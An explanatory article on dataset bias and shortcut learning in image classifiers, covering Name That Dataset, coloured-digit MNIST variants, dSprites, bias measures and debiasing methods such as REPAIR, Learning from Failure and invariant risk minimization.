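# Colored MNIST, dSprites and other controlled tests of which cues neural networks learn

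## What dataset bias is and why artificial images are used to study it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "car" or "boat". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers. People collect and label pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers until the network's outputs match the labels. Any regularity in the collection can affect those outputs, even if nobody intended it. Dataset bias is a regularity that comes from how people gathered or built the data rather than from the task. For example, if every photograph of a boat in a collection shows water, then water predicts the label "boat" in that collection, even though boats can also be on land.

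Boats are usually photographed on water, so it is hard to tell whether a network trained to recognise boats in photographs responds to the boat or to the water. Since about 2018, researchers have therefore studied this question with artificial images, in which they can set colour, shape, size and other properties separately.

### Naming the dataset

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, measured dataset bias with a game they called Name That Dataset. They took 1,000 images from each of twelve well-known collections and trained a simple classifier to tell which collection an image came from. If the collections had all been fair samples of the same visual world, the classifier would have done no better than chance, which was 8%. The best version reached 39%, and its accuracy was still rising with more training images. Some of this is unsurprising, because certain collections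 concentrated on city scenes and others on single objects. But when they repeated the test on cropped pictures of cars from five collections, accuracy was 61%, against a chance level of 20%. One collection favoured side views, and another contained many racing cars.

These signatures matter when a classifier is tested on pictures from another collection. Across six collections, car classifiers scored 53.4% on average when the test images came from their own collection and 27.5% when the images came from the other five. The score is average precision, which rewards finding the cars and penalises false alarms. Torralba and Efros suspected several causes. Collectors select certain kinds of picture, and photographers frame objects in habitual ways. An image search for "mug", for example, returned almost only mugs with the handle on the right. Labellers also disagree about what a category covers.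 Finally, the pictures without the object may be too few or too uniform. A classifier may not learn to distinguish boats from water, for example, unless its training images include plenty of water without boats.

More than a decade later, Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with modern networks, which had to identify which of three huge web collections an image came from. Accuracy on new images was 84.7%, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Liu and He distinguished this kind of bias from social bias. For example, a collection of indoor furniture images may contain no social stereotypes and still represent the world very badly.

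Liu and He found that the features the networks had learned transferred to ordinary object recognition, and took this as a sign that they carried some information about content. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, point to the effects of resizing. The three collections differ in the original size of their images, and shrinking a picture to a network's standard input size leaves faint traces that depend on the original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou gave trained networks 1,000 computer-generated textures with no objects in them, at a size typical of one collection, and the networks assigned between 75% and 83% of them to that collection. Resizing every photograph in two steps, which blurs the traces, lowered accuracy from 84–87% to 68–72%.

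That is still about twice the chance level, and two-step resizing destroys real detail, so the experiment doesn't show that resolution explains everything. Saleknia and Sabokrou also grouped the photographs by content, without using the collection names, and the groups matched the collections only 47% of the time. However much resolution contributed, an accuracy of about 85% was compatible with two very different accounts of what the networks had learned.

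### Cues, shortcuts and ordinary training

A cue is any property of the input that predicts the label. The core cue is the one the task's designer intends the network to use, such as an animal's outline. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but stops predicting it when conditions change.

Papers use this last term differently. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) treats the unreliable cue as the simpler of the two by construction. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, use "shortcut" for the cue that is easier to extract and less predictive. Ease is better left out of the definition, because the experiments are partly meant to test whether networks favour easy cues.

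Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It pools all the training examples and searches for a function $f$ that makes the average error small:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ a penalty for a wrong output. No term in the formula depends on which property of the image produced the output. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the consequence with cows and camels. Most pictures of cows show green pastures and most pictures of camels show deserts, so a network can reach a low training error by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it then mislabels a cow on a beach.

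### Why a good test score does not identify the cue

The usual safeguard is to test the network on data set aside from training. This detects a network that has only memorised its training images, but not one that relies on a shortcut. A random split leaves the same regularities in the training and test data, so a shortcut learned from the training data also works on the test data.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on a toy task, telling stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: recognise the shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or check the location. All three rules work on new images with the same layout, and the network also scored well on them. When Geirhos and colleagues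 moved the shapes to other corners, the network's accuracy fell to the level of guessing because it had learned to use location.

The same thing happens in large datasets, and with cues that people cannot see. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) used ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They assigned each class one of 22 JPEG compression settings, recompressed a chosen share of its images with that setting, and gave the rest a random one. As the share grew, accuracy rose on test images compressed by the same scheme but fell on the original test images. Anyone who looked only at the matching test set would have concluded that the network was getting better at recognising objects.

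Careful preparation can make dataset bias harder to see. MNIST is a database of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Its makers collected digits written by American census employees and high-school students, and mixed both groups into the training and test sets. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that this mixing makes the two sets more alike but removes the evidence of which patterns hold across both groups of writers.

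### Why photographs rarely settle the matter

Adding photographs of cows on beaches helps if someone already suspects that the network relies on grass. In most collections, nobody has listed the candidate cues, let alone labelled them. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on face photographs in which age, gender and ethnicity all predicted the label. The networks were almost perfect on similar photographs, yet none of the three cues accounted for that accuracy. Scimeca and colleagues suspect a further cue that nobody had labelled, though a network that combined the three might produce a similar pattern. An unlabelled cue could be something like JPEG compression settings, which Stojnić and colleagues found to be weakly associated with classes in the original ImageNet, before they had planted any cues themselves.

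Cues in photographs are also hard to separate. The shape, texture and colour of natural objects tend to go together, and a cow on a beach probably stands in different light and at a different distance from the camera than a cow in a field. If the classifier fails on the cow on the beach, any of these differences could be the cause.

Photographs also make it hard to compare cues fairly. One cue may be right 99% of the time and another 70%, or one may fill the image and another only a corner of it, and in photographs these quantities are mostly unknown. Even a known shortcut can be hard to study. Fireboats in ImageNet, for example, have a documented one, the jet of water they spray. But in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), a simple classifier that separated fireboats from lifeboats was already 99.6–100% accurate on held-out photographs, including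 fireboats without a jet, so the shortcut had no visible effect on accuracy. To study it, the researchers had to create the correlation themselves by filtering the training photographs to keep fireboats with a detected jet and lifeboats without one.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used artificial images to control directly how each property relates to the label, which they call "not possible in naturalistic datasets like ImageNet". *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tests its method on synthetic images for much the same reason, since in natural data one rarely knows which visual features caused a prediction.

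### Breaking a planted correlation

The experimenter chooses a few factors, meaning properties that the image generator can set independently, and makes them correlated in the training data. After training, the experimenter tests the network on images without that correlation to see which factor its outputs follow. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) did this in *Learning Not to Learn* by colouring MNIST digits, and Scimeca and colleagues did it with generated shapes from the dSprites dataset.

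Suppose every 1 in the training data is red and every 8 is green, so that digit or colour alone predicts the label perfectly. This is a diagonal training set, because its images occupy the diagonal of a two-by-two grid of digits and colours. The test adds the two missing combinations, a green 1 and a red 8. These are conflicting examples, because the colour indicates one label and the digit indicates the other. The images on the diagonal are aligned, meaning that both cues indicate the same label. The table gives the output of three rules that all have zero training error.

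| Test image | Type | Digit rule | Colour rule | "1" only if red and a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 1 | aligned | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Green 8 | aligned | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Green 1 | conflicting | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Red 8 | conflicting | 8 | 1 | 8 |

With equal numbers of all four images, one can score the network twice, once with the digit as the right answer and once with the colour. Scimeca and colleagues call these scores unbiased accuracies. A network that follows the digit scores 100% for digit and 50% for colour, and one that follows the colour scores the reverse. In general, if each cue has $L$ values, a network that follows one cue perfectly scores exactly $1/L$ on every other cue.

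Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. The rule in the last column scores 75% on both measures, but a network that guesses on every conflicting image also averages 75% on both. We can distinguish them only by looking at individual errors, because the rule always outputs 8 on conflicting images while the guesser outputs a mixture.

The method also misses any cue that the experimenter forgot to separate from the digit's shape. An 8 contains more ink than a 1, so a network that counted coloured pixels would match the digit rule on most test images without recognising any outline, much like the pixel-counting rule for stars and moons. Varying the stroke thickness would reveal this. A control run with colours assigned at random during training is also useful. If the network can't learn the digits even then, its failure to use them in the main experiment is little evidence of a preference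 for colour.

"Preference" here means only that a trained network's outputs follow one cue when another was available. Kim and colleagues describe the problem as ill-posed because many decision boundaries fit the biased training data perfectly. Which of these the network learns must therefore depend on something else, such as its architecture, starting values or training procedure.

### Three designs

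How much a result says about preference depends on how well each cue predicts the label during training, that is, on its predictivity.

In some tests, the shortcut predicts the label better than the intended cue does. Suppose the experimenter mislabels a fifth of the digits, so that the digit agrees with the label 80% of the time, and sets the colour to agree 90% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, then among images where the cues disagree, colour is right in 18 cases for every 8 in which the digit is right. Following colour therefore fits the training data best, and a network that does so shows only that empirical risk minimisation (ERM) has worked as it should. Arjovsky and colleagues used this design for their coloured digits to test whether a different training method can suppress a cue that lowers the training error. It suits that purpose, but it is a poor way to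 learn which cues networks tend to favour.

In the diagonal set, both cues predict the label equally well. Training error therefore can't explain which cue the network uses, so if the same cue wins consistently across many runs, that is evidence of a preference. It doesn't show how strong the preference is, because using that cue didn't reduce the network's training accuracy. The result also depends on the particular values chosen. Colour might win over digit shape when the colours are red and green, but might well lose to the same pair of digits if the colours were two similar shades of red. Scimeca and colleagues give each factor the same number of values, which removes one source of unfairness but doesn't make the values of each factor equally easy to tell apart.

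When the shortcut predicts the label less well than the core cue, a network that follows the shortcut makes more training errors, so this design is the most demanding test of preference. Hermann and Lampinen held a hard cue at 90% predictivity and varied an easy one from 50% to 100%, so the part of their range below 90% qualifies. Hermann and colleagues kept the core cue at 90% and paired it with shortcuts that predicted less well or, in some runs, equally well. Many tests of methods for removing shortcuts also fit this design, but only just. In two of the datasets in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, the shortcut agrees with the label in 98% of training images. A network that follows the shortcut therefore gets only 2% of them wrong, and a large network may avoid even those errors by memorising the exceptions.

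Some use of a weaker cue can also be sensible. When a digit is smudged and could be either a 1 or an 8, a strong red is worth something. In the datasets of Hermann and colleagues both cues are graded and correlated with each other, and even the statistically optimal classifier gives the shortcut some weight. They therefore measure how far a model's decisions follow the shortcut rather than the core cue, and subtract the same quantity for the optimal classifier:

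$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

A positive value means that the network leans on the shortcut more than the training data justify.

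## 2018–2020: Colour planted in handwritten digits

The original MNIST digits have no colour, and nobody needs it to tell a 3 from an 8. In December 2018, Kim and colleagues described how they coloured the digits, and several later datasets copy or adapt their method.

### Ten colours with a random spread

Kim and colleagues chose ten distinct colours and gave one to each digit as its mean colour. Zeros are reddish, for example, and ones are teal. For each training image they then drew a colour $c$ from a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the mean colour $\mu_y$ of the digit $y$, and painted the digit with it on a black background:

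$$c \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_y,\, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the red, green and blue values around the mean. For each test image, Kim and colleagues picked one of the ten mean colours at random, whatever the digit, and drew the final colour around it with the same variance. The test digits therefore have the same range of colours as the training digits, but their colour is unrelated to the label. About one test digit in ten gets the mean colour it had in training by chance, so a network that used only colour would score about 10%.

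The seven versions of the dataset have variances from 0.02 to 0.05, and a smaller variance means a stronger bias. When the variance is small, each digit's colours form a tight cluster that barely overlaps the others, so colour alone identifies nearly every training image. This is close to a diagonal set. When the variance is larger, the clusters overlap more, and some 1s have a colour more typical of 3s. A network that follows colour misclassifies some of those images and can lower its training error by also using shape. Kim and colleagues never gave a training digit another digit's mean colour, so this overlap is the only reason shape would help a network fit the training data.

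Kim and colleagues published their accuracies only as a graph. Ragonesi, Volpi and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation* (2020) and gave numbers. With ordinary training, accuracy on the randomly coloured test digits was 47.6% at 0.02, 66.4% at 0.03, 78.5% at 0.04 and 87.0% at 0.05. Even at 0.02, the strongest bias, the network had learned something about shape, because even if it got all the digits in their usual colour right, it must also have got about 42% of the others right.

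### Recolouring the test digits

To find out what the wrong answers behind the 47.6% accuracy had in common, Kim and colleagues recoloured all the test digits around a single mean colour, such as the red of the zeros, and plotted a confusion matrix. This is a grid with a row for each true digit and a column for each answer. The answers of a network that recognises shapes fall on the diagonal, while a network that follows colour labels every red digit "0", which shows up as a vertical stripe. Kim and colleagues repeated the test for each of the ten colours and found vertical stripes in the ordinarily trained network's grids.

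Some stripes appeared for more than one colour, and the colours of the digits 1 and 3 had the same stripes. The 1s are teal, with red, green and blue values of (0, 128, 128) on a 0–255 scale, and the 3s are bondi blue, (0, 149, 182). These colours are only 58 apart, compared with 442 for black and white. A bluish-green digit could easily be a 1 or a 3, so shape is more useful for those two digits than for one with a distinctive colour. Overall accuracy is an average over all ten digits, so it depends on the palette as well as on the variance.

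Papers disagree about whether the values from 0.02 to 0.05 are standard deviations or variances. Ragonesi and colleagues call them standard deviations, while *Learning Bias-Invariant Representation by Cross-Sample Mutual Information Minimization* (2021) lists the same accuracies under the heading of variance. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a variance of 0.02 is a standard deviation of 0.14, or 36 steps on the 255-step scale, whereas a standard deviation of 0.02 is only 5 steps. The best rule for telling 1s from 3s by these two colours alone would get about 21% of them wrong with a variance of 0.02 and about 31% with a variance of 0.05. If the numbers were standard deviations, the error would be practically zero at 0.02 and about 1% at 0.05. So little overlap seems unlikely to raise accuracy from 48% to 87%, which suggests that variance, the word Kim and colleagues use, is probably right.

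The choice of colours and spread also affects how well methods for suppressing the shortcut work. Kim and colleagues trained a second network to predict the colour from the classifier's internal features, while training those features to make the prediction fail. This raised accuracy at 0.02 to 81.8%. In *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations*, Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) tried the method on digits whose mean colours were as far apart as possible, with standard deviations from 0 to 0.05. It did worse than their naive baseline at every standard deviation except 0, where the two were level.

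### Measuring how much the colour gives away

A variance is an awkward measure of bias, since its effect depends on how far apart the colours are. Li and Vasconcelos (2019), in *REPAIR*, instead measured how well one can predict the label from a chosen representation of the image. For coloured digits, the representation $Z$ is just the three colour values. They define the representation bias of a dataset as

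$$\mathcal{B} = \frac{I(Z;Y)}{H(Y)} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{R}^*}{H(Y)}$$

$H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label $Y$, the uncertainty about the digit before one sees anything. $I(Z;Y)$ is the mutual information, the part of that uncertainty that the colour removes. $\mathcal{R}^*$ is the uncertainty that remains, and Li and Vasconcelos estimate it as the lowest average penalty that a linear classifier can reach from the colour values alone. Using only linear classifiers has little effect on the estimate here, because the best boundary between two equally wide, round clusters is straight.

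The measure is 1 if colour completely determines the digit and 0 if colour gives no information about it. With ten equally common digits, $H(Y)$ is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. If eight digits each had a unique colour and the other two shared one, colour would leave two equally likely digits for a fifth of the images. $\mathcal{R}^*$ would then be $0.2 \times \ln 2 \approx 0.14$ and the bias 0.94. The bias can therefore be high even when colour cannot distinguish two of the digits. It is also a property of the data, so one still has to test a network to learn whether it uses colour.

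Li and Vasconcelos trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on digits coloured by class, with various amounts of spread in each class's colour. They tested it on new digits coloured by the same rule and on the original grey digits. As the spread narrowed and the colour bias rose, accuracy stayed high on the coloured digits but fell on the grey ones. At the highest levels of bias, accuracy on the grey digits came close to 10%, the level of guessing. More training images of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because they would have had the same colours.

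Li and Vasconcelos conclude that the network had learned nothing about digits, which may be too strong. No training digit was grey, so a network that had learned some shapes might still fail on grey digits because the input was unfamiliar. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by testing with the training colours. However, Li and Vasconcelos could raise accuracy on the grey digits by training on a selected subset of the coloured ones, without adding any grey images, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation.

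To make the selection, they gave each example a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and adjusted the weights in alternation with a classifier that sees only colour:

$$\min_{w}\,\max_{\theta}\;\; 1 - \frac{\sum_i w_i \log P(y_i \mid z_i;\theta)}{\sum_i w_i \log p'_{y_i}}$$

The classifier, with parameters $\theta$, learns to predict the digit $y_i$ from the colour $z_i$ as well as it can on the weighted data. The weights then change to make this prediction harder, so a typical red zero loses weight and an unusual teal 3 gains it. The weights also change how common each digit is. The denominator corrects for this using $p'_y$, the weighted share of digit $y$.

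Li and Vasconcelos then tried four rules for discarding examples with low weights, such as keeping every example with a weight of at least 0.5 or keeping the half with the highest weights. All four reduced the bias far more than discarding half the images at random, and networks trained on the remaining images did better on grey digits. But the procedure only works if some images have misleading colours. If the colour clusters don't overlap, colour identifies every digit whatever the weights, and the bias stays at 1.

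### Fixing the share of counterexamples

Later datasets include misleading colours on purpose and in a known quantity. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, call aligned and conflicting examples "bias-aligned" and "bias-conflicting". They drew ten colours at random and paired each with a digit. A digit $y$ gets its own colour $g(y)$ with probability $p$, and otherwise one of the nine other colours:

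$$P(\text{colour } b \mid \text{digit } y) = \begin{cases} p & \text{if } b = g(y) \\ (1-p)/9 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They kept a small random spread around each colour, but this spread no longer controls the bias. When they varied its standard deviation from 0.005 to 0.05, with 99% of the images aligned, ordinary accuracy stayed between 49.7% and 51.0%.

In *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2019) used the same scheme for a dataset called Biased MNIST, but coloured the background and used ten fixed colours. The two-colour version by Arjovsky and colleagues differs from both because they also mislabelled some of the digits.

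If 99% of the 60,000 training images are aligned, 600 are conflicting, which is about 60 for each digit and six or seven for each combination of a digit and a wrong colour. The table gives these numbers for each setting and the accuracy after ordinary training. Nam and colleagues ran the experiment with coloured digits, and Bahng and colleagues ran the one with coloured backgrounds.

| Aligned share | Conflicting images | Per digit | Per digit and wrong colour | Coloured digits: unbiased accuracy | Coloured digits: accuracy on conflicting images | Coloured backgrounds: unbiased accuracy |
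|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 60 | 6 | under 1 | – | – | 10.4% |
| 99.7% | 180 | 18 | 2 | – | – | 33.4% |
| 99.5% | 300 | 30 | 3 | 35.3% | 28.2% | 72.1% |
| 99% | 600 | 60 | 7 | 50.3% | 44.8% | 89.1% |
| 98% | 1,200 | 120 | 13 | 62.3% | 58.1% | – |
| 95% | 3,000 | 300 | 33 | 77.6% | 75.2% | – |

A tenth of an unbiased test set is aligned, so unbiased accuracy is one tenth of the accuracy on aligned images plus nine tenths of the accuracy on conflicting ones. At 99%, assuming perfect accuracy on aligned images, this gives $0.1 \times 100 + 0.9 \times 44.8 = 50.3$. The same assumption reproduces all four of Nam and colleagues' results, so their networks were almost perfect on aligned images, and all the variation comes from the conflicting ones.

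In every row of the table, colour predicts the label less well than the digit does. Even so, the networks of Bahng and colleagues scored only 10.4% with 60 conflicting images, about what colour alone would give. To check this, Bahng and colleagues built a comparison network that processes each pixel separately before averaging, so it can't recognise outlines. It scored 10% at every setting. At the 99.7% setting, which had 180 conflicting images, the standard error over three runs of the ordinary network was 12.1 points, against 2 or less at the other settings. What a network learned at that setting seems to have depended heavily on chance.

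When 1% of the training images were counterexamples, accuracy was 50.3% with coloured digits and 89.1% with coloured backgrounds. Colour in the background may be easier to separate from the digit's outline, but the networks also differed, so neither experiment isolates the cause. Nam and colleagues used a plain network with three hidden layers of 100 units each, while Bahng and colleagues used a convolutional one, which is better suited to recognising shapes. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) tests several bias-removal methods on both kinds of image with a single type of network. One of them, PGI, had the best unbiased accuracy at two settings with coloured digits but did very badly with coloured backgrounds.

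Even a fixed share can mean different things. In *InsideBias*, Serna, Peña and colleagues (2020) used three colours and planted the cue for one digit at a time. If the digit was 4 and the colour red, 90% of the 4s were red and no other digit was, so a red digit was always a 4.

### Swapping the digit and the colour

Nam and colleagues also trained networks on the same kind of data to name the colour, so that the digit became the shortcut. Each property predicted the other 99% of the time, but the results for the two tasks were very different. Networks trained to name the colour reached 99.97% on the unbiased test, practically the same as networks trained without any correlation, while those trained to name the digit reached 50.3%, compared with 96.4% without the correlation.

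Nam and colleagues conclude that a shortcut does harm only if it is easier to learn than the intended cue. They did not measure ease separately, but they recorded the order of learning. When the task was to name the digit, the loss on training images in their digit's usual colour quickly fell to nearly zero, while the loss on images in other colours first rose and began to fall only afterwards. When the task was to name the colour, the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable.

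How well each cue predicts the label still matters when both cues are of the same kind. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* introduces a dataset of handwritten digits with one colour on the left half of the background and another on the right. In one version, the left colour matched the digit's label in 99.5% of the training images and the right colour in 95%. After ordinary training, accuracy was 98.7% on test images where only the right colour was misleading, and 6.5% where only the left one was. When both colours matched the label in 95% of the training images, these accuracies were 91.1% and 87.0%.

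### Putting the counterexamples to use

The order of learning gave Nam and colleagues a way to find conflicting examples without knowing that colour is the shortcut. They train two networks at once. The first, $f_B$, has a training penalty that emphasises examples it already gets right, so it settles on the easy cue. The second, $f_D$, learns from all the examples with the weights

$$W(x) = \frac{\ell(f_B(x),y)}{\ell(f_B(x),y) + \ell(f_D(x),y)}$$

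where $\ell$ is the usual penalty for a wrong answer. If colour misleads the first network, its penalty is large and the weight is close to 1. At 99% aligned, Nam and colleagues report an unbiased accuracy of 74.0%, against 67.3% for Li and Vasconcelos's selection method, which needs to know the colours. When they replaced the first network with an ordinarily trained one, accuracy was only 49.9%. An ordinary network partly learns the digits, so its errors are a poor guide to which examples conflict. The experiments in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* failed to reproduce the reported scores with Nam and colleagues' own code, so the 74.0% needs some caution.

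Bahng and colleagues instead penalised their network for producing features that depend statistically on those of the colour-only network. This raised unbiased accuracy from 33.4% to 64.2% with 180 conflicting images in the training set, and from 10.4% to 22.7% with 60. With 600, accuracy was 88.1%, slightly below the 89.1% from ordinary training.

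## 2019–2021: Colored MNIST with a correlation that reverses

In the ten-colour datasets the digit always determines the label, so a network that recognises every shape can classify every image correctly. Arjovsky and colleagues made this impossible in their dataset, Colored MNIST, by deliberately mislabelling a quarter of the digits. They also made colour a more reliable cue than shape during training, then reversed the correlation between colour and label in the test set.

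### The recipe

The task has only two classes. Digits 0 to 4 get the provisional label 0, and digits 5 to 9 get 1. Flipping each provisional label with probability 0.25 gives the final label. The colour starts as red for final label 1 and green for 0, then switches with probability $p^e$.

Each value of $p^e$ defines an environment, a portion of the data in which a cue agrees with the label at a fixed rate. In the two training environments, $p^e$ is 0.2 and 0.1, so colour agrees with the label in 80% and 90% of images. In the test environment, $p^e$ is 0.9, so colour agrees with the label in only 10% of images. In all three environments, 25% of labels are flipped.

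Because the colour is based on the final label, it also reflects the deliberate labelling errors, which can't be detected from a digit's shape. For example, a 7 that ends up with the label 0 is usually green in training.

### What each cue is worth

A network that recognised every digit and ignored colour would be right 75% of the time in all three environments. A network that used only colour would score 80% and 90% in the two training environments, an average of 85% if they are equally large, and 10% in the test environment. The two kinds of flip are independent, so multiplying the rates at which each cue is right or wrong gives the share of images with each combination.

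| Cues that match the final label | Pooled training data | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Digit and colour | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| Digit only | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| Colour only | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| Neither | 3.75% | 22.5% |

The digit and the colour both indicate the correct label in 63.75 of every 100 training images, and both indicate the same wrong label in 3.75. When they agree, the best guess is therefore the label they share. In the remaining images they disagree, and colour is right in 21.25 and the digit in 11.25. The best guess is thus always the label that colour indicates, and no rule based on these two cues can be expected to exceed 85% accuracy. Colour also gives the best guess within each training environment. Even in the one where it is less reliable, colour alone is right in 20 of every 100 images and the digit alone in 15.

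A network with no bias towards either cue, trained only to minimise errors, would therefore still score 10% on the test, so a low score here is not evidence of a preference for colour.

The digit still affects how confident the network should be. The label indicated by colour has a 94% chance of being right when the digit agrees with it, but only a 65% chance when the digit conflicts with it. The usual training penalty depends on confidence as well as correctness, so under ERM the network can reduce its penalty by learning shapes, even though they can't improve its best accuracy.

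### What ordinary training produced

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small, fully connected networks. The table gives the networks' average accuracies over ten runs, next to the accuracies of simple rules, calculated from the recipe. The grey-image network is a comparison trained and tested without colour.

| Network or rule | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
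| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Colour rule | 85% | 10% |
| Perfect digit rule | 75% | 75% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

The ERM network's training accuracy is 2.4 points above the 85% ceiling. Chance doesn't plausibly explain the gap, because the standard error of that 85% would be about 0.15 points in a training set of 60,000 images. Knowing which environment an image came from wouldn't raise the ceiling, because colour predicts the label better than digit shape does in both environments. The flips are random, so no general property of the handwriting, such as slant or stroke width, predicts them.

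The network must therefore have memorised the labels of some training images, including some whose colour was misleading. If it otherwise followed colour, it labelled about one in six of the misleading images correctly. This memorisation would not help with new images from the same two environments, where accuracy is again limited to 85%.

Memorisation also makes the test accuracy of 17.1% harder to interpret. The network may have scored 7 points above the colour rule's 10% because it had partly learned the digits. Following the digit on about 11% of the images where digit and colour conflict, and colour on the rest, would give 17.1%. The same score could also come from following colour on 82% of all test images and answering at random on the other 18%, which might happen if memorised details disturb the network's output on unfamiliar digits. Errors on images where digit and colour agree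 would distinguish the two explanations, because only random answers would depart from the label that both cues indicate.

### Colour as a difference of two sums

Colour has a second advantage in this dataset, which is that a network hardly has to compute anything to find it. The images have 14 by 14 pixels and two channels, red and green, as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, describe. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, write out the colouring step: a red digit has its grey image in the red channel and zeros in the green one, and a green digit has the reverse. It follows that one can read the colour from

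$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{196} r_i - \sum_{i=1}^{196} g_i$$

where $r_i$ and $g_i$ are the red and green intensities of pixel $i$. For a red digit, $s$ is the total amount of ink, and for a green digit it is minus that amount. The sign therefore gives the colour of every image, whatever the digit. This is a linear rule, with a weight of $+1$ on each red input and $-1$ on each green one, so a network needs no hidden layer to apply it.

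No comparable sum works for the digit. A linear rule would need a single set of pixel weights that gives high scores to the digits 5 to 9 and low scores to 0 to 4, although the digits in each group have little shape in common. Such a rule might do much better than chance, but it is unlikely to be close to perfect.

In the training data of Arjovsky and colleagues, colour is both more predictive than digit shape and easier to extract. Predictivity alone would be enough to explain ERM's low test score, so the score provides no evidence about the effect of ease of extraction. Measuring that effect requires varying the two separately, as later work does.

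### Using the difference between environments

Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, while the digit agrees 75% of the time in both. The change in colour's agreement is a clue that colour is unreliable, but ERM pools the images from both environments and loses this information. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) to use it.

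They divide the network into a representation $\Phi$, which extracts something from the image, and a classifier $w$, which turns that into an answer. IRM searches for a representation on which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

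$R^e$ is the average penalty in environment $e$. For the usual penalties, the condition requires each output of $\Phi$ to have the same average label in every environment. A representation of the digit alone meets this condition, but one that includes colour does not, because a red digit has an 80% chance of label 1 in one environment and a 90% chance in the other.

This problem is hard to solve directly, since checking the condition requires finding the best classifier for every candidate representation. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced it with a version they call IRMv1. The network $\Phi$ now produces the final score itself, and the classifier shrinks to a single multiplier $w$, fixed at 1:

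$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2$$

The gradient in the second term is the slope of the penalty as all the network's scores are scaled up or down together. If the slope is zero in an environment, the scores have the best scale for that environment. If the slope isn't zero, the network is either too confident there or not confident enough.

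Suppose a network classifies the coloured digits by colour alone, with 85% confidence, which matches its accuracy on the pooled data. Its raw output is then 1.73 for red and −1.73 for green. The slope is about 0.087 in the 80% environment, where the network is overconfident, and about −0.087 in the 90% environment, where it is underconfident. The squares of the two slopes add up to 0.015. A network that uses only the digit, with 75% confidence, has a slope of zero in both environments.

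The colour network still has the lower ordinary penalty, by 0.28 over the two environments. The IRMv1 objective is therefore lower for the digit network than for this colour network only if $\lambda$ is above roughly 19. In the setup Kamath and colleagues describe, $\lambda$ is 1 for the first 50 to 250 training steps and then jumps to a value between 100 and a million. A network that always outputs zero also has no slope, but its ordinary penalty is higher than the digit network's.

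### How far the method got

IRMv1 raised test accuracy from 17.1% to 66.9% and lowered training accuracy from 87.4% to 70.8%. Training accuracy had to fall because a network that ignores colour can't exceed 75% unless it memorises images. The grey-image network reached 73.0% in the test. After correcting for the flipped labels, this means it assigned about 96% of the test digits to the correct half.

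If memorisation played no part in the IRM network's training accuracy, its two scores imply that its answer matched the digit on roughly 91% of the images where colour and digit pointed to the same answer, and on roughly 85% of those where they pointed to different answers. The 6-point gap suggests that colour still had some influence. But most of the network's shortfall seems to come from its being worse than the grey-image network at recognising digits. The test score varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and Arjovsky and colleagues had used the test environment to choose the settings for IRM, so 66.9% is probably a little high. Koyama and Yamaguchi got 59.2% in their own runs.

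Arjovsky and colleagues point out that Colored MNIST doesn't show what is distinctive about IRM. The mixture of digits is the same in all three environments, so a method that makes the network's features similar across environments, separately for each label, could in principle do equally well.

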